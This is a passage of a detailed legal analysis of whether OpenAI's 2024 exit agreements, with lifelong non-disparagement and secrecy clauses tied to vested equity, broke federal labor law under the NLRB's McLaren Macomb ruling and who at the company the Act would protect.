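# Were OpenAI's exit agreements lawful? The 2024 arguments from McLaren Macomb and California law

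## What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, and who questioned it

For several years, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company, even truthfully. The clause had no end date, and signers also promised to keep the agreement secret. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) made the practice public on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, and within days lawyers and forum users were arguing about whether it was legal.

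Some critics argued that the clauses were unlawful, meaning they broke a statute and could bring a penalty or an order against OpenAI. Others argued that the clauses were unenforceable, meaning a court would not make the signer obey them. Those who called the clauses unlawful relied mainly on *McLaren Macomb*, a National Labor Relations Board (the Board) decision of 21 February 2023. The Board is the federal agency that decides cases under the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the 1935 statute that protects most private-sector employees, unionized or not, when they act together over pay and working conditions. *Employers Settling In One Year After NLRB Severance Ruling* (Ryan, 2024), an article from the legal news service Law360, summarized the decision as holding that employers break federal labor law when they offer severance agreements that stop employees from discussing the employer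 or the agreement.

### Equity at OpenAI

The pressure to sign came from the way OpenAI paid people. Alongside a salary, employees received profit participation units (PPUs), which carry a contractual right to share in the company's future profits but no ownership of the company. The units vest, meaning that employees earn them gradually by staying. People in the technology industry generally regard vested equity as theirs to keep, like salary already paid. Piper wrote in a thread, reproduced in *OpenAI: Exodus* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), that many OpenAI employees got more of their compensation from PPUs than from base pay.

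OpenAI was a private company, so holders could not sell those units on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranged roughly once a year. One former employee recalled that OpenAI had not even let her donate her units or give them to a colleague. With the company valued at about $80 billion in May 2024, a former employee's vested units could be worth millions of dollars, but only if OpenAI let them take part in a tender offer.

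### The exit documents

The paperwork employees signed when they joined OpenAI made them limited partners in the entity that issued their units. One clause, which Mowshowitz transcribed, gave a departing partner 60 days to sign a "general release of claims" against the partnership and the other partners. Otherwise the units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero". This applied to vested units, since a separate clause already returned unvested ones to OpenAI.

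Nobody Piper spoke to at the company had thought much about the line. It contained little to alarm them, since a general release, as lawyers commonly understand the term, is a promise to give up legal claims against the other party and does not restrict speech.

The General Release and Separation Agreement, which staff received when they left, went much further. Besides the release, it contained an arbitration clause, a non-solicitation clause (which typically bars poaching staff or clients) and several restrictions on what the signer could say or do. Vox published its second report on 22 May and added three versions of the exit papers the next day. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, reproduces the most important passages.

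In the non-disparagement clause, the employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". That sentence sets no time limit, and Piper described the ban as lasting for the rest of the signer's life. It also covers true statements and information that isn't confidential. Piper's example was a former employee who tells a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper is poor. That remark might be allowed because it isn't "reasonably calculated" to harm OpenAI's reputation, but a critical article would be harder to defend.

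Not everyone who signed read the clause so strictly. Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI and become head of research at the AI evaluation group METR, recalled assuming that it could not possibly cover true or reasonable criticism. People also disagreed about the sentence just before it, in which the employee promised not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with staff, founders, suppliers and investors. The LessWrong post took this to forbid anything that might make the company less valuable. Jacob Hilton, another former employee who had been under one of the agreements, thought this was a wild misreading and that the sentence was about stealing business relationships. The post, which was not written by lawyers, was updated with a note conceding that he might be right.

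Under the secrecy clause, the employee promised to keep the terms of the agreement, and any sum paid under it, confidential "now and forever". A former employee from OpenAI's early nonprofit years described receiving an email that lifted the non-disparagement promise, wanting to say so in public, and realizing that the agreement still forbade any mention of its existence. The former employee said nothing until the company's HR department gave permission.

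Under the liability clause, breaking the promises of confidentiality, non-disparagement, non-competition or non-solicitation was a material breach, and the employee would owe "all damages OpenAI might incur". The quoted wording sets no limit. Writers on LessWrong worried that a single critical blog post could in principle cost someone more than they owned. Barnes and Hilton both thought that OpenAI would have badly hurt itself by suing a former employee over reasonable criticism. That is probably true, but it would do little to reassure anyone deciding whether to publish.

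The partnership clause and the separation letter both allowed departing employees 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week to find a lawyer, a company representative answered that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When a second employee asked for two more weeks, another representative said that not signing "could impact your equity".

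One former employee turned down the first agreement and hired a lawyer. In its later papers, OpenAI dropped the warning that his units would disappear and told him instead that he would be ineligible for future tender offers unless he signed. The partnership's founding documents gave the company some basis for this, because they left participation in tender offers to its absolute discretion. They also allowed the company to reduce the vested holdings of anyone it had dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion".

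### From a refusal to a release

The story came out because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign the exit agreement. He had resigned by 18 April 2024, saying that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence. He believed that by refusing he was giving up units that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody who had refused before Kokotajlo, but several other former staff later reported that they had not signed, in some cases because OpenAI had never presented them with the agreement.

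Piper's first report appeared on 17 May. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality". If so, Kokotajlo still had his units, and OpenAI would not have carried out the threat on which the arrangement depended. Former employees told Piper that not cancelling equity would be a big change.

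On 18 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized on Twitter. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said he had not known about it, and invited worried former employees to contact him.

Vox's second report, on 22 May, made that account harder to believe. According to Gizmodo's summary of the leak, *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, senior executives had signed the documents. Altman had signed the partnership's founding documents, dated 10 April 2023, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee about the 60-day rule. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it only about a month earlier. The leak shows that the power to cancel vested units was in the company's basic legal documents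 as well as in a form letter from HR. It doesn't prove that Altman had read the clause, since chief executives sign many documents without reading them.

The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee, probably covered only a few senior people. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about the agreements.

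### How many people signed

No public count of signatures exists. The figure in circulation comes from *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which estimated that "over 500 people may have signed". It compiled a list of former OpenAI staff, partly from data collected by a project called AI Watch, and reasoned that most of them would have signed because so much money was at stake. The number therefore describes a pool of people who could have signed. The true figure could be higher because the list was incomplete, or lower because OpenAI did not offer the agreement to everyone. Some people on the list had also left before 2019, when OpenAI was purely a nonprofit and had no units to threaten.

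When the post appeared, only five people had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. The post suggested that many others, especially those now working in AI policy, were probably still bound. Piper disagreed in the comments. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release had since told her they were free. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email. People who signed earlier did not reliably get it, but could obtain a release by writing to HR. Piper's evidence seems stronger because it came from the former employees themselves, while the post relied on public announcements that most people had little reason to make.

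### Who said it was illegal

People on internet forums brought *McLaren Macomb* into the discussion. Those who cited it against OpenAI were apparently not lawyers, and the lawyers who commented mostly relied on other arguments.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was the first to cite the National Labor Relations Board's McLaren Macomb ruling, before any of the exit documents were public. William Saunders, a safety researcher who had resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, had written on the site about his departure but would not say why he left. Habryka asked him whether he had signed a non-disclosure agreement on leaving and pointed him to the ruling in case it helped. Habryka was not writing as a lawyer and had not seen an exit agreement; he inferred that one existed from how quiet former employees were. A self-described layman replied that he understood managers to fall outside the ruling,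 and that Saunders might count as one. Another participant warned Saunders that getting the agreement struck down would not guarantee him any money and could hurt his job prospects.

After Piper's first report, a commenter on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, cited the ruling as 372 NLRB No. 58, along with section 12964.5 of the California Government Code, which concerns agreements that stop workers from disclosing conduct they reasonably believe to be unlawful. The commenter claimed no legal qualifications and worked from Piper's article. They thought the California section might not cover general criticism of unsafe research, and the Board's decision might be too closely tied to collective bargaining to apply. They also thought that what OpenAI had told employees about their equity when it hired them would probably matter more. Later in May, an anonymous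 user also cited the NLRA and the 2023 ruling in the discussion under Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*.

The longest argument from a lawyer was *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, an EA Forum post by a writer using the name Vilfredo's Ghost. The writer judged the agreement "completely unenforceable", with two caveats, on general principles of contract law. The writer also acknowledged having no license in California or Delaware, not having researched either state's statutes, and not having seen the contracts, and begged a California lawyer to check the analysis. A pseudonymous opinion on unseen documents is weak evidence by itself, though anyone can check the reasoning against the published text.

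Matt Bruenig is the only named commentator who specializes in labor law. He writes a newsletter about the Board's decisions, and OnLabor identifies him as the lawyer for employees who challenged the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson's non-disparagement agreements before the Board. He first responded within days of Piper's report, telling OpenAI's former staff on Twitter, "If this is you, hire me." He also observed that federal law forbids rules against speaking out about working conditions but permits rules unrelated to them. This argument, which rests on the NLRA, could help or hurt people who mainly wanted to talk about AI safety, depending on whether what they said was connected to working conditions. His reported remarks did not mention *McLaren Macomb* by name, and nothing suggests that he had read the exit papers when he made his offer.

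For the second Vox report, Piper consulted four experts in employment and labor law. She quoted Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment attorney, who said in an emailed statement that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual." Benton-Hayes was the only named lawyer from California, whose law most plausibly governed the agreements. In the quoted remark, she was judging industry practice and did not cite a statute or case. Vox did not specify which documents she had read.

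Whistleblower Network News drew on Piper's reporting to argue that agreements like OpenAI's violate the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the Commission. No law-firm note or legal-press article from 2024 appears to name both OpenAI and *McLaren Macomb*. That is a little surprising, because only two days after the Board issued that ruling, Fortune (2023) reported that the lawyer Lisa Bloom had applied it to Twitter's severance deals. OpenAI backed down within a week, which may have left law firms with little to advise on.

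Barnes, who had signed the agreement, also reported a legal opinion secondhand. She wrote on LessWrong that she understood from recent legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, especially under a strict reading of the non-disparagement clause. Her adviser may have been the only lawyer in the debate to have examined a signed copy. Barnes did not name the adviser or give the reasons for the advice.

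## Do the clauses break federal labor law?

The federal labor law argument against OpenAI rests on two passages of the NLRA. Section 7 gives employees the right to form unions, bargain collectively and engage in "other concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". "Concerted" roughly means that employees act together, or that one acts on behalf of others. Two engineers who compare their equity grants are using their Section 7 rights. Section 8(a)(1) forbids an employer to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce employees" who use those rights. The Board has long held that people keep their Section 7 rights after they leave a job.

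### The McLaren Macomb ruling

McLaren Macomb is a hospital in Mount Clemens, Michigan. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024), the hospital furloughed eleven employees who greeted patients and visitors at its surgery center when pandemic orders barred nonessential staff from working. In June 2020 it made the furloughs permanent. The eleven had recently gained union representation, but the hospital bypassed the union and offered them severance agreements directly.

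Anyone who signed would receive severance pay and give up legal claims over the job. Signers could disclose the agreement's terms only to a spouse or to legal and tax advisers, unless a court or agency compelled them to say more. They also promised never to make statements to the hospital's employees or the general public that "could disparage or harm the image of" the hospital, its affiliates or their staff. A signer who broke these promises would owe damages and legal fees.

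The administrative law judge who first heard the case found that the hospital had unlawfully bypassed the union, but upheld the two clauses. Two Board decisions from 2020, *Baylor University Medical Center* and *IGT*, largely required that result. Under those decisions, an employer could offer such an agreement if signing was voluntary, if the terms covered only conduct after employment and did not affect accrued benefits, and if the circumstances were not otherwise coercive, as they would be if the employee had been unlawfully fired.

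The Board overruled both decisions in February 2023, with one member, Marvin Kaplan, dissenting in part. It returned to examining the wording of the agreement, and asked whether offering it had a "reasonable tendency" to interfere with, restrain or coerce employees in using their Section 7 rights. The test is objective, so the employer's motives don't matter, and neither does whether anyone signs. The NLRB's announcement of the ruling, *Board Rules that Employers May Not Offer Severance Agreements*, described the offer as itself an attempt to deter employees from using their rights, at a time when they may feel they must give up those rights to get the money.

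*Counsel for the General Counsel's Answering Brief to the Respondent's Exceptions*, filed by Laura Bandini in May 2026, describes the Board's reasoning in *McLaren Macomb* in detail but asks the Board to abandon the ruling. Bandini represents the Board's General Counsel, who prosecutes cases before it. By her account, the Board objected to the non-disparagement clause because it had no time limit, covered a long list of people connected with the hospital, and was not limited to statements so disloyal or false that the Act stops protecting them. The clause could have stopped a former employee from telling a newspaper about a labor dispute or helping the Board investigate one. The Board thought the confidentiality clause would prevent signers from discussing the offer with their union, or with former colleagues who were deciding whether to accept the same deal.

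Employers could still ask for a waiver of Section 7 rights if it was "narrowly tailored". Jennifer Abruzzo, then General Counsel, gave examples in a memorandum a month later. According to the law firm Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?*, she thought an employer might lawfully ban statements made knowing they were false or with reckless disregard for whether they were true.

Kaplan agreed that this hospital had broken the law, but only because it had also bypassed the union. In his view, no earlier decision had found an otherwise law-abiding employer in violation merely for offering "language that could possibly be interpreted as limiting Section 7 rights".

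### OpenAI's clauses under the test

OpenAI's non-disparagement clause closely resembled the hospital's. It was wider in that it covered statements to any third party, but narrower in that it applied only to statements made in a manner "reasonably calculated" to harm the company's reputation, whereas the hospital's clause covered anything that "could" do so. That limit probably wouldn't make the clause lawful, because employees who complain in public about how a company treats its staff often mean to embarrass the company into changing, and the Act protects them when they do. The clause also had no end date and no exception for true statements.

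According to Venable, an administrative law judge applied *McLaren Macomb* in *Detrex Corporation* in May 2026 and likewise found a ban on "any disparaging or defamatory remarks" unlawful, partly because it had no time limit. OpenAI's best defense under this test would be an exception elsewhere in the agreement that clearly left signers free to discuss working conditions and talk to the Board.

The case against the promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's business relationships is weaker. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, read it as a ban on stealing those relationships. Bandini lends that reading some support, arguing that a reasonable employee would take similar words in another agreement to be about poaching staff.

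The secrecy clause also looks unlawful under *McLaren Macomb*. Departing OpenAI staff faced much the same decision, and the clause stopped those who had signed from telling later leavers what the agreement said or whether OpenAI had made concessions. The Board gave almost exactly this reason for rejecting the hospital's clause. But this was the newest part of the ruling. The Board had to overrule two further decisions, *S. Freedman & Sons* and part of *Shamrock Foods*, to reach it, and Bandini writes that the Board had never before held such a clause unlawful.

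OpenAI's agreements differ most from the hospital's in their equity condition. The hospital offered severance pay that the eleven workers would not otherwise have received, while OpenAI told people they would lose units they had already earned if they did not sign. If making new money depend on silence is coercive, threatening to take away existing compensation is presumably more coercive.

This difference could matter even if the Board restored the more lenient test from 2020. The judge who upheld the hospital's clauses under that test noted that they "did not impact" the workers' "previously accrued benefits". In *IGT*, as quoted in JD Supra's *The End of an Era*, the Board relied on the agreement being "entirely voluntary" and not affecting "pay or benefits that were established as terms of employment". OpenAI's threat to cancel vested units doesn't easily fit either description. The company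 could answer that the units came with this condition from the start, so nobody ever had an unconditional right to them. That answer depends on whether the condition was valid under contract law. The company would also have to explain why a promise to sign a general release should have included a promise of silence.

The case in which Bandini filed her brief, *Valley Radiology*, is closer to OpenAI's facts than the hospital case. Leena Mammen, a radiologist, resigned in July 2023, less than a year after accepting a job with a $50,000 signing bonus. Her contract treated the bonus as a loan that the employer forgave month by month, so she still owed part of it. The employer offered to let her keep that part if she signed an agreement with non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. She didn't sign, and filed a charge with the Board. In March 2026 a judge applied *McLaren Macomb* and found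 that the offer broke the law.

Mammen was a highly paid professional who had left by choice, and her case involved no other alleged violation. So it doesn't seem to matter that OpenAI's former employees had mostly resigned, while the hospital had laid its workers off. Bandini argues that the offer to Mammen would have been lawful under the 2020 test because it took away no accrued benefit. She had not yet earned the rest of her bonus, whereas OpenAI's former employees had already earned their vested units.

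### Speech about work and speech about AI

The main difficulty, as the labor lawyer Bruenig pointed out, is that federal law protects speech about working conditions, and people who left OpenAI over AI safety often wanted to talk about other subjects. This objection is harder to answer than the EA Forum commenter's concern that the ruling might be too closely tied to collective bargaining. That concern was probably too cautious, since Mammen's case involved no union.

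A former employee who writes that OpenAI uses its control over tender offers to keep staff quiet is making a statement about pay, which is at the center of what Section 7 protects. The writer would still need some connection with other employees, such as a wish to help colleagues get better terms. Someone pursuing a purely personal grievance over a bonus might not be protected.

A statement that managers punished colleagues for raising safety concerns would also have a good claim to protection. Discipline and dismissal are working conditions, whatever the dispute was about. If researchers lose their jobs or influence for objecting to a product launch, a former colleague who says so publicly is speaking about how the company treats its employees.

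A statement that OpenAI is building systems that could endanger the public is much harder to bring under the law's protection. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), technicians in a dispute with a television station handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programs. The leaflets did not mention the dispute, and the Supreme Court allowed the station to fire them. Criticism of OpenAI's models or its plans for artificial general intelligence looks more like those leaflets than like a complaint about pay. The speaker could try to connect the criticism to work, for example by arguing that impossible deadlines kept the safety team from doing its job. But Kokotajlo's stated reason for resigning, his loss of confidence in the company, is mainly about the public.

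Even so, someone who only wanted to talk about AI risk could have benefited from *McLaren Macomb*. The Board examines what a clause would discourage employees in general from saying. A ban on all disparagement covers complaints about pay as well as warnings about AI, so it can be unlawful because it bars the complaints, even if the person who files the charge never intended to complain about pay. If the Board then strikes out the whole clause, it no longer prohibits the warnings either.

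Bandini disputes this step, arguing that *McLaren Macomb* treats any clause as a waiver of rights if someone could possibly read it to cover protected activity. She also thinks that former employees have comparatively little at stake, since they no longer benefit from better conditions at their old workplace. This second argument seems to fit OpenAI poorly, because its former staff still depended on the company to sell their units.

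### What a successful charge would bring

An employee normally has six months from a violation to file a charge with the Board. By the time Vox broke the story, anyone who had received their exit papers before mid-November 2023 was too late to file a charge over the offer itself. Kokotajlo, who left in April, had until about October.

In her memorandum *Guidance in Response to Inquiries about the McLaren Macomb Decision* (2023), Abruzzo took the position that the ruling also applied to older agreements. The law firm Ogletree Deakins' *Practical NLRB Advisor Issue 24* (2023) reported her view that a charge would not be too late as long as the employer still maintained or enforced the unlawful terms. On that view, people who had signed years earlier could still have filed in May 2024, despite the six-month deadline. OpenAI then began releasing them, which would have started the six months for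 anyone who received a release. Former staff with mutual clauses, which OpenAI did not promise to lift, would have had longer.

The Board cannot fine an employer for an unlawful severance agreement. It usually orders the employer to stop, withdraw the unlawful terms and post a notice of employees' rights. The judge in *Valley Radiology* ordered the employer to offer Mammen the agreement again without the two clauses, but refused to order it to forgive the rest of her bonus. A similar order against OpenAI would have removed the restrictions on speech. But the company could still have tried to write a narrower clause that allowed criticism of working conditions and banned other criticism, in which case the order would have been of little use to people worried about AI risk.

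A labor board case would also have been slow. Mammen filed her charge in August 2023. The Board's regional office issued a complaint in September 2025, a judge ruled in March 2026, and the employer then took the case to the Board. OpenAI dropped its clauses within a week of Piper's first report. There is no public sign that anyone filed a charge over the exit agreements, and after May 2024 most former staff had little to gain from one.

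If OpenAI had sued a former employee for criticizing the company, the employee could have argued in defense that the non-disparagement clause violated federal labor law. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a court must hear a company's argument that the promise it was being sued on broke federal antitrust and labor law. The same principle ought to help the former employee, but *Kaiser Steel* involved a different section of the NLRA and a contract with a union, so it is less certain that a court would apply it here. OpenAI's agreement also contained an arbitration clause, so a private arbitrator might have decided the case instead of a court.

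People who help the Board have firmer protection. Bandini argues for a more lenient rule but still says that an employer may not use a lawful severance clause to sue a former employee for giving testimony to the Board.

### The ruling since 2024

*McLaren Macomb* has been a weak precedent since 19 September 2024, after the OpenAI story broke, when the Sixth Circuit heard the hospital's appeal and enforced the Board's order in full without endorsing the new test. The Board had ruled against the hospital because of the clauses' wording and because the hospital had bypassed the union, which made the offer unlawful even under the 2020 test. The judges accepted the second reason and declined to rule on the first. They noted that the hospital had raised the question of whether the Board's approach was consistent with the Act, and that courts no longer had to defer to the Board's reading of it.

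Abruzzo's successor, acting General Counsel William Cowen, withdrew her memorandum on 14 February 2025, as the NLRB's list, *General Counsel Memos*, confirms. The withdrawal removed the official support for treating old agreements as a continuing violation, but it could not change the ruling, because only the Board can overrule its own precedents.

In April 2026 the Board applied *McLaren Macomb* in *Prime Communications* and agreed with a judge that a severance agreement's non-disparagement clause was unlawful. Its two Republican members, James Murphy and Scott Mayer, made clear that they were following the ruling only because it was precedent and were open to reconsidering it. By tradition, the Board needs three votes to overturn a significant precedent. On 7 August the Senate confirmed James Macy as the third Republican member, giving the party a 3–1 majority, according to the law firm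 Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

On 26 August 2026, the current General Counsel, Crystal Carey, published *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, which lists precedents she wants the Board to revisit. She put *McLaren Macomb* first but told regional offices to keep prosecuting cases under existing law. The Board's new majority reversed its first precedent on 23 September, in a decision about how employers may discipline workers for outbursts (Law360, *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*). Public reports up to late October 2026 contain no decision overruling *McLaren Macomb*, so it appears to remain the law, though the Board could change it in *Valley Radiology*.

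The courts could also undermine *McLaren Macomb*. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit rejected *Cemex*, another Board ruling from 2023, which concerned union elections. Bloomberg Government's *Sixth Circuit Dumps NLRB's Cemex Ruling to Police Elections* (2026) reported the court's view that the Board had made a general rule under the guise of deciding a single dispute. An employer could say the same of *McLaren Macomb*, especially since the Board didn't need its new test to rule against the hospital. The Board's defenders would reply that it was restoring an older rule. The Sixth Circuit's decision may carry little weight in California, where OpenAI is based, because the Ninth Circuit, which covers the state, enforced *Cemex* in 2026.

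Whether agreements like OpenAI's break federal labor law depends largely on what the Board puts in place of *McLaren Macomb*. Under Carey's preferred test, a clause would be unlawful only if it explicitly waived Section 7 rights and was not narrowly tailored. Her office thinks Mammen's non-disparagement clause fails that test because it mentions administrative proceedings and allows testimony only under a subpoena or court order. A general ban on disparagement that never mentions labor disputes or government agencies would pass, and OpenAI's probably would too, unless some exception in the agreement had the same defect. Carey's second choice is to return to the 2020 test. Employers generally liked that test, but under it OpenAI would have to explain why vested units were not an accrued benefit.

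## Was the person who signed protected?

Whichever test the Board uses, an exit agreement can normally violate the NLRA only if the company offers it to someone the Act counts as an employee. The Act excludes many people who manage others or set company policy, so two people leaving OpenAI could have received identical agreements but had different rights under the Act.

Leaving the company does not end the Act's protection. Under Section 2(3), the term "employee" is not limited to "the employees of a particular employer". The Board has applied this to former employees in decisions going back to 1947, which the majority cited in the NLRB's *McLaren Macomb* (2023). In her 2023 memorandum, Abruzzo added the practical reason that former employees can give the Board evidence and tell others about the conditions they worked under.

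The Act also covers professionals. Section 2(12) defines a professional employee as someone whose work is mainly intellectual and varied, involves consistent discretion and judgment, and requires advanced knowledge usually gained through long specialized study. Many AI researchers fit that definition. A doctorate, a large equity grant or a title such as "senior researcher" doesn't exclude anyone, because the Act's exclusions depend on authority over other employees or over the employer's policy.

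### Supervisors

In 1947 the Supreme Court held that foremen at the carmaker Packard were employees under the Act and could unionize. Congress reversed this the same year by excluding "any individual employed as a supervisor". The Court later explained that an employer is entitled to the undivided loyalty of the people who represent it.

Section 2(11) lists twelve powers that can make someone a supervisor: to hire, discharge, suspend, lay off, recall, transfer, promote, reward or discipline other employees, to assign them, to "responsibly" direct them, and to settle their grievances. A person needs only one of these powers, or the power to "effectively" recommend one of these actions, so someone who cannot hire or fire anyone may still be a supervisor. The person must hold the power in the employer's interest, and using it must take "independent judgment" and not be "merely routine or clerical".

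The NLRB defined the vaguer terms in *Oakwood Healthcare, Inc.* (2006), a dispute over whether a Michigan hospital's charge nurses, who oversee a patient care unit during a shift, could vote in a union election. It defined "assign" as giving an employee a place of work, a time of work, or significant overall duties. Putting a shop worker in charge of restocking shelves is therefore an assignment, but telling the worker to restock the toasters before the coffeemakers is not.

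Responsible direction requires accountability. The employer must have given the person authority to direct the work and correct it when necessary, and the person must face some adverse consequence for failing to do so. The hospital showed that it had disciplined a charge nurse for making unfair assignments, but the Board thought this proved only that the nurse was accountable for her own work.

Independent judgment means forming an opinion by weighing information, free from other people's control. A manager who only follows detailed instructions, evens out workloads, or makes the single obvious choice isn't exercising it. The Board once refused to count ordinary professional or technical judgment used in directing less skilled staff. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Kentucky River* (2001), holding that the amount of discretion matters, whatever its kind. This helps OpenAI, since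 a senior researcher's decisions about who should do what are often technical.

The Board found that twelve permanent charge nurses were supervisors because they matched individual nurses' skills to individual patients' needs. The hospital hadn't shown that the nurses who took turns in the role spent a regular and substantial part of their time on it, so they were not supervisors. The Board cited older cases in which as little as 10 to 15 percent of a person's working time had been enough.

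The dissenting members would have limited "assign" to decisions about an employee's job classification, work site or hours, and warned that the majority's definition could exclude almost all staff nurses. The majority answered that it would judge each case on its facts. On the same day, it found that the "lead persons" in *Croft Metals* were not supervisors. Federal courts have continued to use the *Oakwood* definitions, as an appeals court did in *National Labor Relations Board v. Sub Acute Rehabilitation Center at Kearny, LLC* in 2017.

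The party claiming that a person is a supervisor has to prove it by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). In a case over the exit agreements, that party would be OpenAI. A job title or written job description would not be enough, because the Board looks at the authority people actually have and the work they do.

### Managerial employees

The Board developed the exclusion for managerial employees in the 1940s, though the Act's text does not mention it. The exclusion covered people who "formulate, determine and effectuate management policies". Around 1970 the Board tried to narrow it to managers whose union membership would create a conflict of interest in labor relations. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that attempt in *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), a case about 25 buyers who purchased supplies for an aerospace plant. The Court held that Congress meant to exclude everyone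 who was truly managerial, and left the Board to examine the buyers' authority and decide whether they qualified.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Yeshiva University* (1980) shows that professionals can fall into this category too. The faculty of each school at Yeshiva effectively decided its curriculum, grading system, admission standards and course schedules. Administrators followed the overwhelming majority of their recommendations on hiring and tenure, and one school's teachers had blocked its proposed move to Brooklyn. The Board argued that the professors were exercising professional judgment in their own interest. Five of the nine justices disagreed, reasoning that a university like Yeshiva depends on its faculty's professional judgment to set and carry out its policies.

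OpenAI could try to extend this reasoning to its senior researchers by arguing that an AI company's most important policies concern research. The argument would almost certainly work for someone like Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist who left in May 2024. It is much weaker for people who decided how to run an experiment but not which models the company would build or release. Advising on policy also differs from controlling it. Yeshiva's administrators nearly always followed the faculty's recommendations, whereas a safety researcher who resigned because executives ignored warnings would have a good argument that their advice never controlled policy.

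As with supervisors, having "manager" in a job title doesn't by itself make someone a managerial employee. In a more recent case, an NLRB regional official found that nurses called "care managers" were neither managerial employees nor supervisors. OpenAI would probably have to prove managerial status too, since it would be the party trying to exclude someone from the Act.

### The forum argument about William Saunders

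These exclusions came up on LessWrong after Habryka pointed Saunders to *McLaren Macomb*. A reader replied that the ruling doesn't cover managerial employees, probably including Saunders, and cited the word "Excluded" on page 11 of the decision.

That passage doesn't support the conclusion. It describes the bargaining unit, the group of workers whom the union represented, and comes from the Board's order telling the hospital to bargain with the union before furloughing anyone in that group. Under "Excluded", *McLaren Macomb* lists managerial employees and supervisors, but also pharmacists, physical therapists, social workers and a librarian, who don't lose their rights under the Act by being outside one union's unit. A unit at a factory in Fort Dodge, Iowa, listed in the NLRB's *Recent Election Results*, also excludes "professional employees", whom the Act expressly covers.

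Many managers fall outside *McLaren Macomb* because the ruling applies Section 7, which gives rights only to employees. Congress and the courts have excluded supervisors and managerial employees from that term.

Another participant objected, mistakenly, that the ruling covered only "hostile" severance agreements. The Board held that an overbroad agreement is coercive "regardless of the surrounding circumstances". The participant also thought the outcome might depend on whether Saunders had been an independent contractor and how long he had worked at OpenAI. The Act does exclude independent contractors, but Saunders's account of three years on OpenAI's research teams and a promotion sounds like ordinary employment. Length of service is not part of either the supervisor or the managerial test.

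### Three people at OpenAI

A research engineer with no reports is almost certainly protected. Such an engineer may have great freedom in choosing methods, but this involves judgment only about their own work. OpenAI's best argument would concern hiring, because engineers at technology companies often interview candidates, and the power to effectively recommend a hire counts as supervisory authority. Giving one opinion among several, which a manager can overrule, probably doesn't amount to that power. The answer could change if the company routinely hired whomever the engineer recommended.

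The status of a technical lead who sets tasks but cannot hire or discipline anyone is much less certain. According to the Congressional Research Service, people with significant duties such as hiring and firing are clearly supervisors, and the disagreements concern people with minor supervisory duties. A lead who compares researchers' skills and decides which of them will own a project for the next several months looks much like the permanent charge nurses. A lead who breaks an agreed project into small tasks, or lets team members choose their own, looks more like the lead workers whom Congress meant to keep within the Act.

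The outcome would also depend on whether the lead got a worse review when other people's work went wrong, and on how regularly they served in the role. Without those facts, the case could go either way. OpenAI would have to prove its claim, so thin or evenly balanced evidence would favor the lead.

Saunders was probably a supervisor. In *William_S's Shortform*, he wrote that OpenAI had promoted him to "managing a team of 4 people", which studied the internal features of language models and released a tool called the transformer debugger. People who manage a small team at a technology company usually assign its projects, review its members' performance and recommend raises or promotions. Any of these could meet the test if he used real discretion and the company generally followed his recommendations.

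His post doesn't mention any of those powers or say whether he still managed the team when he left. If he only coordinated the research while someone more senior handled assignments, reviews and pay, he may have been an employee. The managerial exclusion, which the LessWrong reader had in mind, fits him less well than the supervisor exclusion, because leading four people on an interpretability project is very different from setting OpenAI's policy.

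Estimating how many signers were outside the Act would require similar details about each of them. If every manager at OpenAI had four reports, roughly one person in four would be a manager, but a single team is too small a sample to support that assumption. Counting job titles would also miss technical leads who have supervisory powers and include managers who don't.

### The protection supervisors do have

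Supervisors are protected only where this is needed to protect employees. The main case is the NLRB's *Parker-Robb Chevrolet, Inc* (1982). Terry Doss, a crew chief at a car dealership and an admitted supervisor, attended a union meeting. The dealership then fired several salesmen. Doss asked two managers why, said one of the men was among their best, and was fired too. An administrative law judge found Doss's dismissal unlawful because it was part of a wider effort to discourage union support.

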